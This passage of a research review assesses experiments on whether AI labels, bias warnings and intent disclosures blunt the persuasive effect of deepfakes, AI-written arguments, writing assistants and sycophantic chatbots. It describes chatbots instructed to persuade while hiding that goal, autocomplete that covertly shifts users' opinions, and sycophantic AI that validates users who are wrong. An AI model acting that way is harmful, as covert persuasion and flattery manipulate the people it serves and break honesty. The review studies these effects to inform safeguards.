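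The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the fact-check worked in only one of them. Perhaps a fact-check can clear someone of a specific scandal more easily than it can remove the impression left by an offensive speech. A fact-check also gives viewers much more information than the words "AI GENERATED". Dan's result shows that lasting harm is not inevitable after people watch a deepfake, but it doesn't show that a short label would prevent that harm.

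It is also unclear how much of the harm depends on video. Dan found no substantial damage from text-only fakes. But *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that people believed deepfakes about as much as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio, and that information about deepfakes and reminders about accuracy only sometimes weakened their effects. Both findings could be right if video affects feelings more than beliefs. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* and found inconclusive evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive, noting that many of the experiments had not compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation.

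### Do the experiments show a real failure to disregard fakes?

Spearing and colleagues found the same pattern twice with about 250 people per group, which addresses the concern that Clark and Lewandowsky's groups were too small. Their estimates of R are higher than 37%, but the studies used different cases, warnings and questions, so this doesn't show that the smaller experiment underestimated the influence in its own case.

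Another objection is that participants may have felt pressure to answer from the only evidence they had. Someone who knows nothing about John Carter except that he confesses in a video might answer "maybe yes" because the researchers evidently expect an opinion. The option "impossible to say" should have reduced this pressure. The larger study reduced it further by giving participants a briefing with other information and mixing the questions about Whittaker with unrelated ones, such as whether the police had handled the case well. In its first experiment, participants also had to describe what had happened in their own words before any question mentioned Whittaker's guilt. But the deepfake was still the only evidence of who had been driving, so these measures only partly answer the objection.

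Excluding inattentive participants could also have made Clark and Lewandowsky's warning look less effective. In the first two experiments, viewers who heard the confession had to remember where Carter said he had hidden the money. Anyone who stopped listening after learning that the video was fake would have failed this test and been dropped from the results. After exclusions, the first experiment had 100 people in the control condition and only 75 in the warned condition, which could be chance but is consistent with this problem. Spearing and colleagues kept all their participants in the analysis and still found that much of the influence remained, so these exclusions cannot explain the general pattern.

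The people in the larger study's videos were fictional, so its results may not apply to real politicians. Participants had no prior opinion of Carter or Whittaker, so a single video could greatly change how they saw him. Voters already know something about a real candidate, which might make both the deepfake and the warning less influential. The experiments on Pelosi and Buma show that deepfakes can affect people's opinions of real politicians, but they don't show how much a specific warning would help.

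*Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age*, from Toronto Metropolitan University, describes an experiment in which participants saw deepfakes of Barack Obama asking for donations and of Dr. Oz, a US government official, promoting a dubious health product. A clear on-screen statement that the video was a deepfake greatly reduced trust in the video and its source. This is good evidence that people can notice and use a prominent label, but not that the label neutralizes the video's influence.

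The most serious objection is that the fake videos were part of invented stories. People watching a crime film don't conclude that the murderer is innocent because an actor is playing him. Participants in the Carter experiments may similarly have judged that Carter was probably guilty within the story because he confesses in it. To follow the warning, they had to treat one part of the story as false while accepting the rest. If they didn't make that distinction, we can't infer much from their answers about how they would react to a deepfake of their own mayor.

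Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some participants misunderstood the question about guilt, but they found no sign of this in participants' explanations. Some participants engaged with the evidence as intended, such as one who answered "maybe not" and wrote, "I can't say based on a fake video." But participants misunderstood at least one other question. In the first experiment, the researchers asked whether the video showed "what actually happened," to find out whether people thought it was manipulated. Some answered that noise had covered part of the conversation, and others that Carter had only described the bribe, not taken it on camera. The researchers discarded these answers as meaningless. The question about guilt was simpler, but people could have interpreted it in more than one way too.

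The larger study has the same weakness, because Whittaker, the crash and the witness were all invented. A better test would show some participants a deepfake about a real person and a real event, with a specific warning, and show others no video. This would be harder to justify ethically, because if the warning failed, some participants might leave with a worse opinion of an innocent person. Research on debriefing suggests that explaining the deception would not always correct that opinion.

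## Does an AI label make an argument less persuasive?

In most experiments since 2024, people who were told that an argument came from an AI found it about as persuasive as people who weren't told. This fits the juror research, which suggested that labels would weaken arguments less than they would weaken fabricated confessions, because readers can still consider an argument's reasons after learning that AI wrote it.

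### Labels on written arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the most direct test, the Stanford experiment on policy messages. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, supporting a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose issues on which few people hold firm opinions, so that the messages would have some influence for a label to reduce. Some participants read that the author was an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy," others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest learned nothing about the author.

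The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Across both labeled groups, 92.0% of participants believed the label, and the figure was 94.6% among those told that an AI had written the message. Yet the average shift was only 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). If people's earlier views are used as the baseline, the messages labeled as AI-written kept about 100% of their influence. At the lower end of the interval, the label would have removed about 18% of it.

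This estimate may slightly understate the effect of learning that an AI wrote the message, because 31% of the people who saw no label already thought so. The label therefore changed the beliefs of at most about two thirds of readers. Even if the whole effect came from those readers, the lower end of the interval would be less than 3 points out of nearly 10.

People may slightly prefer human authors. Messages with the AI label persuaded people 1.04 points less than messages with the human label, but the difference was not significant. The gap grew to 1.82 points when the researchers dropped participants who disbelieved the labels (p = 0.063), and among older people it was about 3 points, which was significant. However, Gallegos and colleagues point out that human writing would usually carry no label under the proposed rules, so the unlabeled group is the better comparison for judging those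 rules.

A more serious limitation is that the label described the AI as an expert, which no labeling law would require. That description may have offset some of the distrust that a plain label would cause.

### Doubting the article but not the policy

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, reports an experiment with a plainer label. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read a mock BBC News article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. One version only praised the policy, and the other also discussed its costs. For half the participants, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

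The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It lowered support for the policy by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale (the 95% interval for the change, calculated from the published p-value, is roughly −0.11 to 0.06). Wang and his colleagues suggest that support depends on long-standing political views, which a single label is unlikely to change.

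The same could be true of a single article. The researchers asked about support only after people had read the article, and every group read it, so the experiment can't show whether the article changed anyone's mind. If it didn't, the label had no influence to remove. The experiment is good evidence that a label can make people doubt an article, but weak evidence about whether a label makes the article less persuasive.

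Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived accuracy. The difference may be due to the word "expert" or to participants' familiarity with AI. Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of the British public, about half of whom had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Gallegos and colleagues recruited from an online panel whose members tend to know more about it. Some of the British participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. Judging from the published figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among them, compared with 0.24 among those who had not read it. If unfamiliarity causes much of the distrust, labels may cause less distrust as people get used to AI.

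### When the AI answers back

A chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons, so its identity might matter more than that of an article's author. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. About half believed a conspiracy theory, and the rest held another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Each had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert."

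Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. It made no significant difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert, or whether the chatbot wrote in a more human style. The data were more than 500,000 times as likely under a model without these factors as under one that included them, a ratio called a Bayes factor. That figure overstates the evidence about identity alone, because the larger model also included writing style and several interactions, and a Bayes factor penalizes each unnecessary term.

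In their comments at the end, 21% of the "expert" group suspected they had talked to an AI, 45% clearly described a person, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change did not differ significantly between those who suspected an AI and those who described a person. Dropout was also higher in the expert group, at 47.5% compared with 42.7%, but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

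The experiment had no unlabeled group. Its comparison should, if anything, make an effect easier to find, because people who believe they are talking to a human expert are further from the truth than people who see no label.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with an intent disclosure, a notice of what a system is trying to make a person believe or do, and how. They ran the experiment in late July 2026, days before the EU began requiring that people be told when they are talking to an AI. Each of 1,500 British adults gave an opinion on one of 60 policy issues, talked with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and gave an opinion again. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

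The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and introduced its arguments as part of a campaign for the policy. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that persuasion was its goal. Its instructions were the same in every conversation, and it had no information about which notice the participant had seen.

One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying they were talking to a chatbot. This group had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the conversation. The third group's card added that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion," named the position it would defend, and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

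| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the chatbot's position (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Residual influence (R) | 100% | 104% | 50% |
| Said they had talked with an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed during the conversation | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's factual claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The AI label made almost no difference to how much people's opinions shifted. After adjustment for initial opinions, the shift was 0.06 points larger with the label than without it, well within the bounds of the equivalence test described earlier. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

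Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterward, so they had not overlooked it. It only repeated what they already knew. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% still remembered seeing one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* similarly found that a basic AI notice in a live chat did not significantly change how people saw the chatbot.

The experiment therefore shows that a label is useless when people already know they are talking to an AI. It cannot show whether knowing this matters, because almost everyone knew. The experiments by Gallegos and Boissin do test this, because they changed what people believed about the source, and the change had little effect on persuasion.

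The intent disclosure cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2), and it reduced the estimated shift on all 60 issues. People who saw the disclosure were more aware of being persuaded, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They also argued back more and rated the chatbot colder and more manipulative. They did not become noticeably angrier, which counts somewhat against reactance as the explanation.

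Even so, the disclosure left half of the chatbot's influence in place. One reason is that only 79% of the people who saw the disclosure remembered it. In an exploratory analysis, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who took it in, which would still leave roughly a third of the chatbot's influence.

The disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Learning that someone wanted to hide something may raise more suspicion than learning that they want to persuade you. People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may also be reluctant to admit that it succeeded. The experiment measured opinions only right after the conversation, so a sleeper effect could later shrink the reduction in persuasion.

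The experiment may also understate the notice's benefit, because participants had to complete two rounds of conversation. Someone who saw the same notice in a real campaign could close the window.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a smaller effect from a warning about political bias. In this American experiment, ChatGPT was asked to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 people, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. All participants knew they would be talking to ChatGPT. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning told people that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party and described political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%, with an interval from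 16% to 40%, so R is about 72%.

In both experiments, the chatbot was less persuasive when people learned something about its aims or loyalties. Similarly, in the mock-jury experiments, suspicion of a prosecutor's motives helped jurors disregard evidence. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was arguing for the consensus of academic economists, so people who were warned kept more of their misconceptions.

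### Why some studies find that labels do reduce persuasion

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI was much less persuasive when people knew it was an AI than when they thought it was human. The 554 participants, from Britain and the United States, had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines. Some debated a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group talked with it about the fire department. Relative to the control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by 13.8 points among people who thought they were debating a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

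Ballot and his colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would feel less threatened by a machine, but participants found the AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom. The researchers suggest that health matters more to people personally than most of the topics in Boissin's experiment, and that people had become warier of chatbots by the time of their own experiment.

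Participant selection could also have widened the gap. The researchers excluded and replaced 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that group. The people who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the excluded people had changed their minds only as much as those who knew they were debating an AI, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 6. The supposed humans also had elaborate backstories, which may have made them seem unusually neutral. The experiment shows that pretending to be human can make a chatbot more persuasive, but without an unlabeled group it can't show whether labeling a chatbot makes it less persuasive.

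Several other studies compare an AI with a human or an institution. *Artificial Influence?* reports an experiment with 1,690 Americans who held false or unsupported beliefs. According to Boissin and colleagues, AI-written corrections in that study were more persuasive when people thought a human expert had written them. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, people agreed more with health corrections from a government health authority than with those from a chatbot or from no stated source. A respected source can therefore make a message more persuasive, even if an AI label doesn't reduce its persuasiveness compared with no label.

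People do not always prefer human sources, though. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites an analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 participants. The analysis found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes about equally, and that AI was less effective only at changing what people intended to do.

The quality of the message also matters. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, but the effect was smaller when the arguments were strong. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that messages full of evidence, like the ones they used, may be unusually resistant to labels. A label might weaken a personal story more, because the story's persuasiveness depends on someone having lived through it.

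Other studies appear to disagree because they measured belief in headlines or images rather than the persuasiveness of arguments. Altay and Gilardi, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), found that labels lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines, including true ones and ones written by humans. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Headlines and images like these present claims without reasons, so readers have little to judge them by except their source, whereas readers of an argument can also evaluate its reasons.

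### Do people fail to discount the argument, or judge it on its merits?

A label may fail to change how persuasive an argument is for two different reasons. People may think they should discount the argument but be unable to, which would be mental contamination. Or they may know that an AI wrote it, decide that this is irrelevant, and judge the argument by its content, in which case there is nothing to correct.

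The second explanation fits these experiments well, because people had little reason to discount the arguments in them. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the errors in their messages, and Boissin's chatbot argued against beliefs that experts reject. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to check 12,681 factual claims from their conversations and rated 95.7% of them accurate.

The accuracy ratings in the Stanford experiment support the same conclusion. If readers had lost confidence in the message but failed to adjust their opinions, they should have rated it as less accurate, but their ratings were not significantly lower. The British readers rated the labeled article as less accurate but did not become less supportive of the policy. That looks more like a failure to discount the article, but only if it had influenced their support in the first place.

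The effect of the intent disclosure also suggests that people can discount arguments when they have a reason that seems relevant to them. After the disclosure, they discounted about half of the chatbot's influence, much as Kassin and Sommers's mock jurors disregarded the inaudible recording.

However, the effect of the intent disclosure is hard to square with the idea that people judge arguments purely on their merits. The chatbot's claims were about equally accurate in all three groups, so people who cared only about the evidence should have been equally persuaded. Some extra caution would have been sensible, because a speaker instructed to persuade will probably leave out facts that favor the other side, and a selective list of true facts can still mislead. But the participants may just as well have been resisting a chatbot they found manipulative, without thinking about what was missing.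 A 50% reduction in persuasion might be too small, too large or about right, depending on what the chatbot omitted.

Judging an argument on its merits is also harder when it relies on facts that readers cannot check. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the same persuasive instructions reduced the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. A reader who ignored the label on such a message would be relying on many false claims, even if she followed the reasoning perfectly. The newer chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made far fewer errors, so ignoring the label did much less harm.

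### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

Testing labels on accurate messages cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that people will be just as persuaded with a label as without one. Researchers would need to vary the quality of the arguments as well as the label, and to include a group that reads no argument.

They would also need to tell some readers how reliable the AI is. A plain AI label does not do this, and a reader who thinks that anonymous humans invent statistics as often as chatbots do has no reason to respond to it. A notice could say, truthfully, that the model that wrote the message had invented half of the statistics in a recent test. The two explanations then make different predictions about bad arguments:

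| Argument and notice | If readers judge on the merits | If readers fail to discount |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument whose evidence readers can check, AI label | Persuades as much as without the label | Persuades as much as without the label |
| Argument with an error that readers can spot, AI label | Persuades little, with or without the label | Still persuades readers who have spotted the error |
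| Argument that depends on an invented statistic, notice about the model's reliability | Persuades much less than without the notice | Persuades almost as much as without the notice |

Researchers should also ask a separate group how much a reader should trust each message, given the notice. If people say the invented statistic deserves little weight but are strongly influenced by it when they read it themselves, they fail by their own standard. This has already happened in a simpler task, the color-guessing experiments by Ota, Ciston and colleagues.

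Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test with arguments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They had ChatGPT write a deliberately one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one. The misleading article made people agree more with claims such as that lower taxes for high earners would benefit all of society. It did so under both a ChatGPT byline and a human one, and the effects did not differ significantly.

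Before reading, one group learned that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims because they cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate. This explanation lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence.

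These results favor the view that people fail to discount what AI writes, since readers trusted AI less but were still swayed by its article. But each group had only about 100 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit from the warning. The article also made a case that some politicians and economists defend, so a reader could find parts of it reasonable while distrusting its author. An invented statistic would be a cleaner test, because its only support is its source's word.

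In the second experiment, a debunking after the article reduced its influence, and combining the debunking with the earlier warning eliminated it. Readers could evidently give up the article's conclusions, but they needed to know what was wrong with the argument, and neither the byline nor a general warning about AI included that information.

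## Do warnings protect people who write with an AI or ask it for advice?

Unlike people who read a labeled message, people who write with an AI or ask it for advice requested its help, so they have little reason to see it as an attempt to persuade them. They also supply part of the content. A writer works the AI's phrases into her own text, and a person seeking advice tells the story the AI responds to. If their opinions change along the way, they may think they changed their own minds.

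### A writing assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

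Some of the same researchers then tested whether warnings help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (Science Advances, March 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Both are also described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others used an assistant that favored the tests and suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing Tab. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

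People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Reading the list before writing had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influenced people partly by leading them to put biased views into their own writing. Repetition could also explain some of the difference between the assistant and the list, since people who used the assistant kept seeing its suggestions as they wrote.

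About 30% of those who used the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who declined may have differed from the unaided writers from the start.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Opinions again moved toward the AI's position, but not in the control group.

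About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterward. Participants' opinions still shifted, and neither approach detectably reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

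The warnings may still have helped a little. If the researchers divided participants evenly among a control group, an unwarned group and two warned groups, each had about 274 people. With groups of that size, researchers can usually detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which might be a quarter of a point on this scale. They could easily have missed a warning's effect if it reduced a half-point shift by a third, although measuring people's earlier opinions makes the test more sensitive.

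The warnings may also have been too vague. Science News compares them with ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes. A writer who knows only that an assistant is biased must still work out the direction of the bias. That direction also mattered in the anchoring experiments.

### Why writers feel in control

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how a writing assistant can influence people who feel in control of their text. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, showing each a replay of their session, and analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

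The suggestions appeared after a writer had paused for about two seconds, often while thinking about what to say next. Writers then began to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. Many kept anything they did not actively disagree with, then reworded it and added examples from their own lives. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong." Another denied being influenced by the AI, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions."

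These writers were right that they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the AI offered. A person can agree with every sentence in an essay that leaves out most of what she would otherwise have said. In the 2023 experiment, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the assistants must have caused this difference.

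The influence seems to have extended to sentences that people wrote themselves. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of discussing it in their own words. Some of this association may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, but the interviews suggest that the AI caused at least some of it. One participant noticed that the suggestions were too positive and argued against them, but was still writing about a topic the AI had introduced.

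This could explain why the warnings failed. The people in the interviews were already looking for claims they disagreed with. A warning about bias encourages writers to do that, but it does not show them which ideas are missing.

Bhat and colleagues suggest that people persuade themselves when they put the AI's ideas into their own words, since people tend to find arguments they have developed themselves more convincing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments cannot distinguish between several possible mechanisms. People may change their opinion to match what they have written because they dislike being inconsistent, they may infer their opinion from their own text, or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily after they have written about them.

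If either of the first two mechanisms is at work, a warning should help a writer who then thinks of the text as the AI's, but probably not one who already thinks of it as her own. If the cause is that one side's arguments come to mind more easily, a warning should do little, because it doesn't supply arguments for the other side. No experiment has tested these predictions. Naaman protects himself by writing down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

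### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship.

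In June 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested warnings against this influence in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot, sending it eight messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable." One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

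- The AI label read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery warning said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The harm warning added that this had been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no label. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | AI label | Flattery warning | Harm warning |
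|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly change whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

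The evidence for such a gap is weaker than the paper's title implies when the outcome is people's belief that they were right. The explicit warnings lowered this belief by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and perceived objectivity by 0.11. These estimates are almost the same size, though only the effect on objectivity is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the intervals for both warnings include reductions in belief larger than that. The gap is clearer for willingness to make amends, where the interval for the harm warning rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

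Calculating R would require a comparison group that talked with a less flattering chatbot, such as the neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which presented several perspectives without taking a side. If flattery had raised people's belief that they were right by half a standard deviation, the data would be consistent with the harm warning removing between none and 40% of this influence.

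A warning that led people to ignore a flattering chatbot could also leave them worse off. The chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, but talking with it still made people's choices more accurate on average when there was a correct answer.

### Why might trust fall while influence remains?

The simplest explanation is that the warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot too little. If lowering trust by one standard deviation lowered people's belief that they were right by half a standard deviation, a 0.18 drop in trust would lower that belief by only 0.09, which is about what the researchers found. A more convincing warning might then also reduce the chatbot's influence.

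Another possibility is that flattery works through feelings that warnings don't change. The banners did not significantly change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues cite 2010 marketing research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, in which flattery still affected people who recognized it as insincere. A user may feel better about what she did even if she knows the chatbot would have sympathized with anyone.

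However, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, suggests that sycophantic chatbots change people's opinions mainly by presenting one-sided facts, and that validation mainly explains why people enjoy using them. In three experiments with 3,285 people, talking about politics with these chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

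In a personal conflict, most of the facts come from the user, but a chatbot can still leave out the other person's side. In a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, a sycophantic AI was less likely than a non-sycophantic one to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A warning that the chatbot may be flattering the user doesn't tell her what a fairer adviser would have said, much like a correction that offers no alternative explanation.

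In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even these users could become dangerously confident in false beliefs, and warning them did not fully solve the problem, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. A simulation cannot show how real people respond, but it suggests that a warning can fail even when people heed it and reason well.

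People may also believe the warning but think it applies to others. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and the students in the anchoring experiments showed it. A banner about what a chatbot "may" do makes it easy for users to assume the warning isn't about them. A user who is sure she was right has no reason to think the chatbot agreed with her to flatter her. Ibrahim and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it. They could have asked participants how much the chatbot had flattered them and how much it would flatter someone else.

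If the problem is what a chatbot leaves out, changing what people ask might help more than warning them about its answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested this with 60 people who ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then revised them. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. About half also learned to keep their own assumptions out of their questions and to ask for criticism, and the rest learned general tips for using chatbots. The specific training made the AI less likely to repeat people's mistakes in the same position in the ranking, but it did not significantly improve their final decisions. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, and because everyone saw the video, it cannot show whether the warning itself helped.

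### Why did disclosing intent work better?

The intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested halved a campaign chatbot's influence, but explicit warnings about bias and flattery had no detectable effect on influence. No study has compared these notices in the same setting, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The intent disclosure was more definite than the flattery warning because it stated the chatbot's goal. The warning said only that the chatbot "may" agree with users who are wrong, even though the researchers had told it to take the user's side in every conversation. A participant could believe the warning and still think the chatbot agreed with her because she was right.

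People may also have been more willing to resist the campaign than the flattery, because they could keep the opinion they started with. Resisting the flattery may have required them to admit that they had treated another person badly. The warning about ChatGPT's political bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment fits this explanation, because it gave people a reason to keep their existing views. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit it less well. If people used the disclosure mainly to defend their existing views, it should have provoked more counterarguments from opponents of the policy than from supporters, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant difference.

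For writing assistants, the form of the interaction could matter more. People can argue with a chatbot, and those who saw the intent disclosure did so more often. To do the same, a writer who has restated the AI's point and illustrated it from her own life would have to dispute her own text.

The experiments' methods may explain some of the contrast. Unlike Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Ibrahim and colleagues asked for people's judgments only after the conversation, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

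Researchers could test both kinds of notice on both kinds of chatbot to find out whether definiteness or motivation matters more. Some users of a campaign chatbot would read a vague notice saying only that it may try to persuade them, and some users of a flattering chatbot would read a definite one saying that it has instructions to justify whatever they did. If definiteness matters more, the definite notice should work better than the vague one with both chatbots. If motivation matters more, even the definite notice should do little against flattery.

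## Can a label be made stronger without casting doubt on true content?

A plain AI label barely makes arguments less persuasive, and vague warnings barely help people who write with an AI or ask it for advice. Designers could try to strengthen a label by rewording it, making it more noticeable or showing it at a better moment. But labeling rules usually cover AI-generated content whether it is true or false, so a label that makes people more skeptical can make them doubt true content too. It can also change how they judge unlabeled content.

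### Does it help to say that content may mislead?

Wittenberg and colleagues compared process-based and harm-based labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Most participants saw a label in a small banner below the image. Participants first said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the claim the image implied.

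In the first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label said that the post contained "media that was generated using artificial intelligence." The alternatives were "Artificial," "Manipulated" and "False," and the "False" label said that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the media. Labels in the second experiment said that the image was AI-generated, that it was "edited or digitally altered," or that it "could mislead people," or combined one of the first two statements with the third. The table shows how much each label changed belief compared with no label. The figures marked "about" are calculated from averages in the paper.

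| Experiment and label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| First: AI-generated | −0.14 |
| First: Artificial | about −0.20 |
| First: Manipulated | −0.27 |
| First: False | −0.23 |
| Second: AI-generated | about −0.23 |
| Second: Altered | about −0.17 |
| Second: Could mislead | about −0.21 |
| Second: Altered and could mislead | −0.28 |
| Second: AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 |

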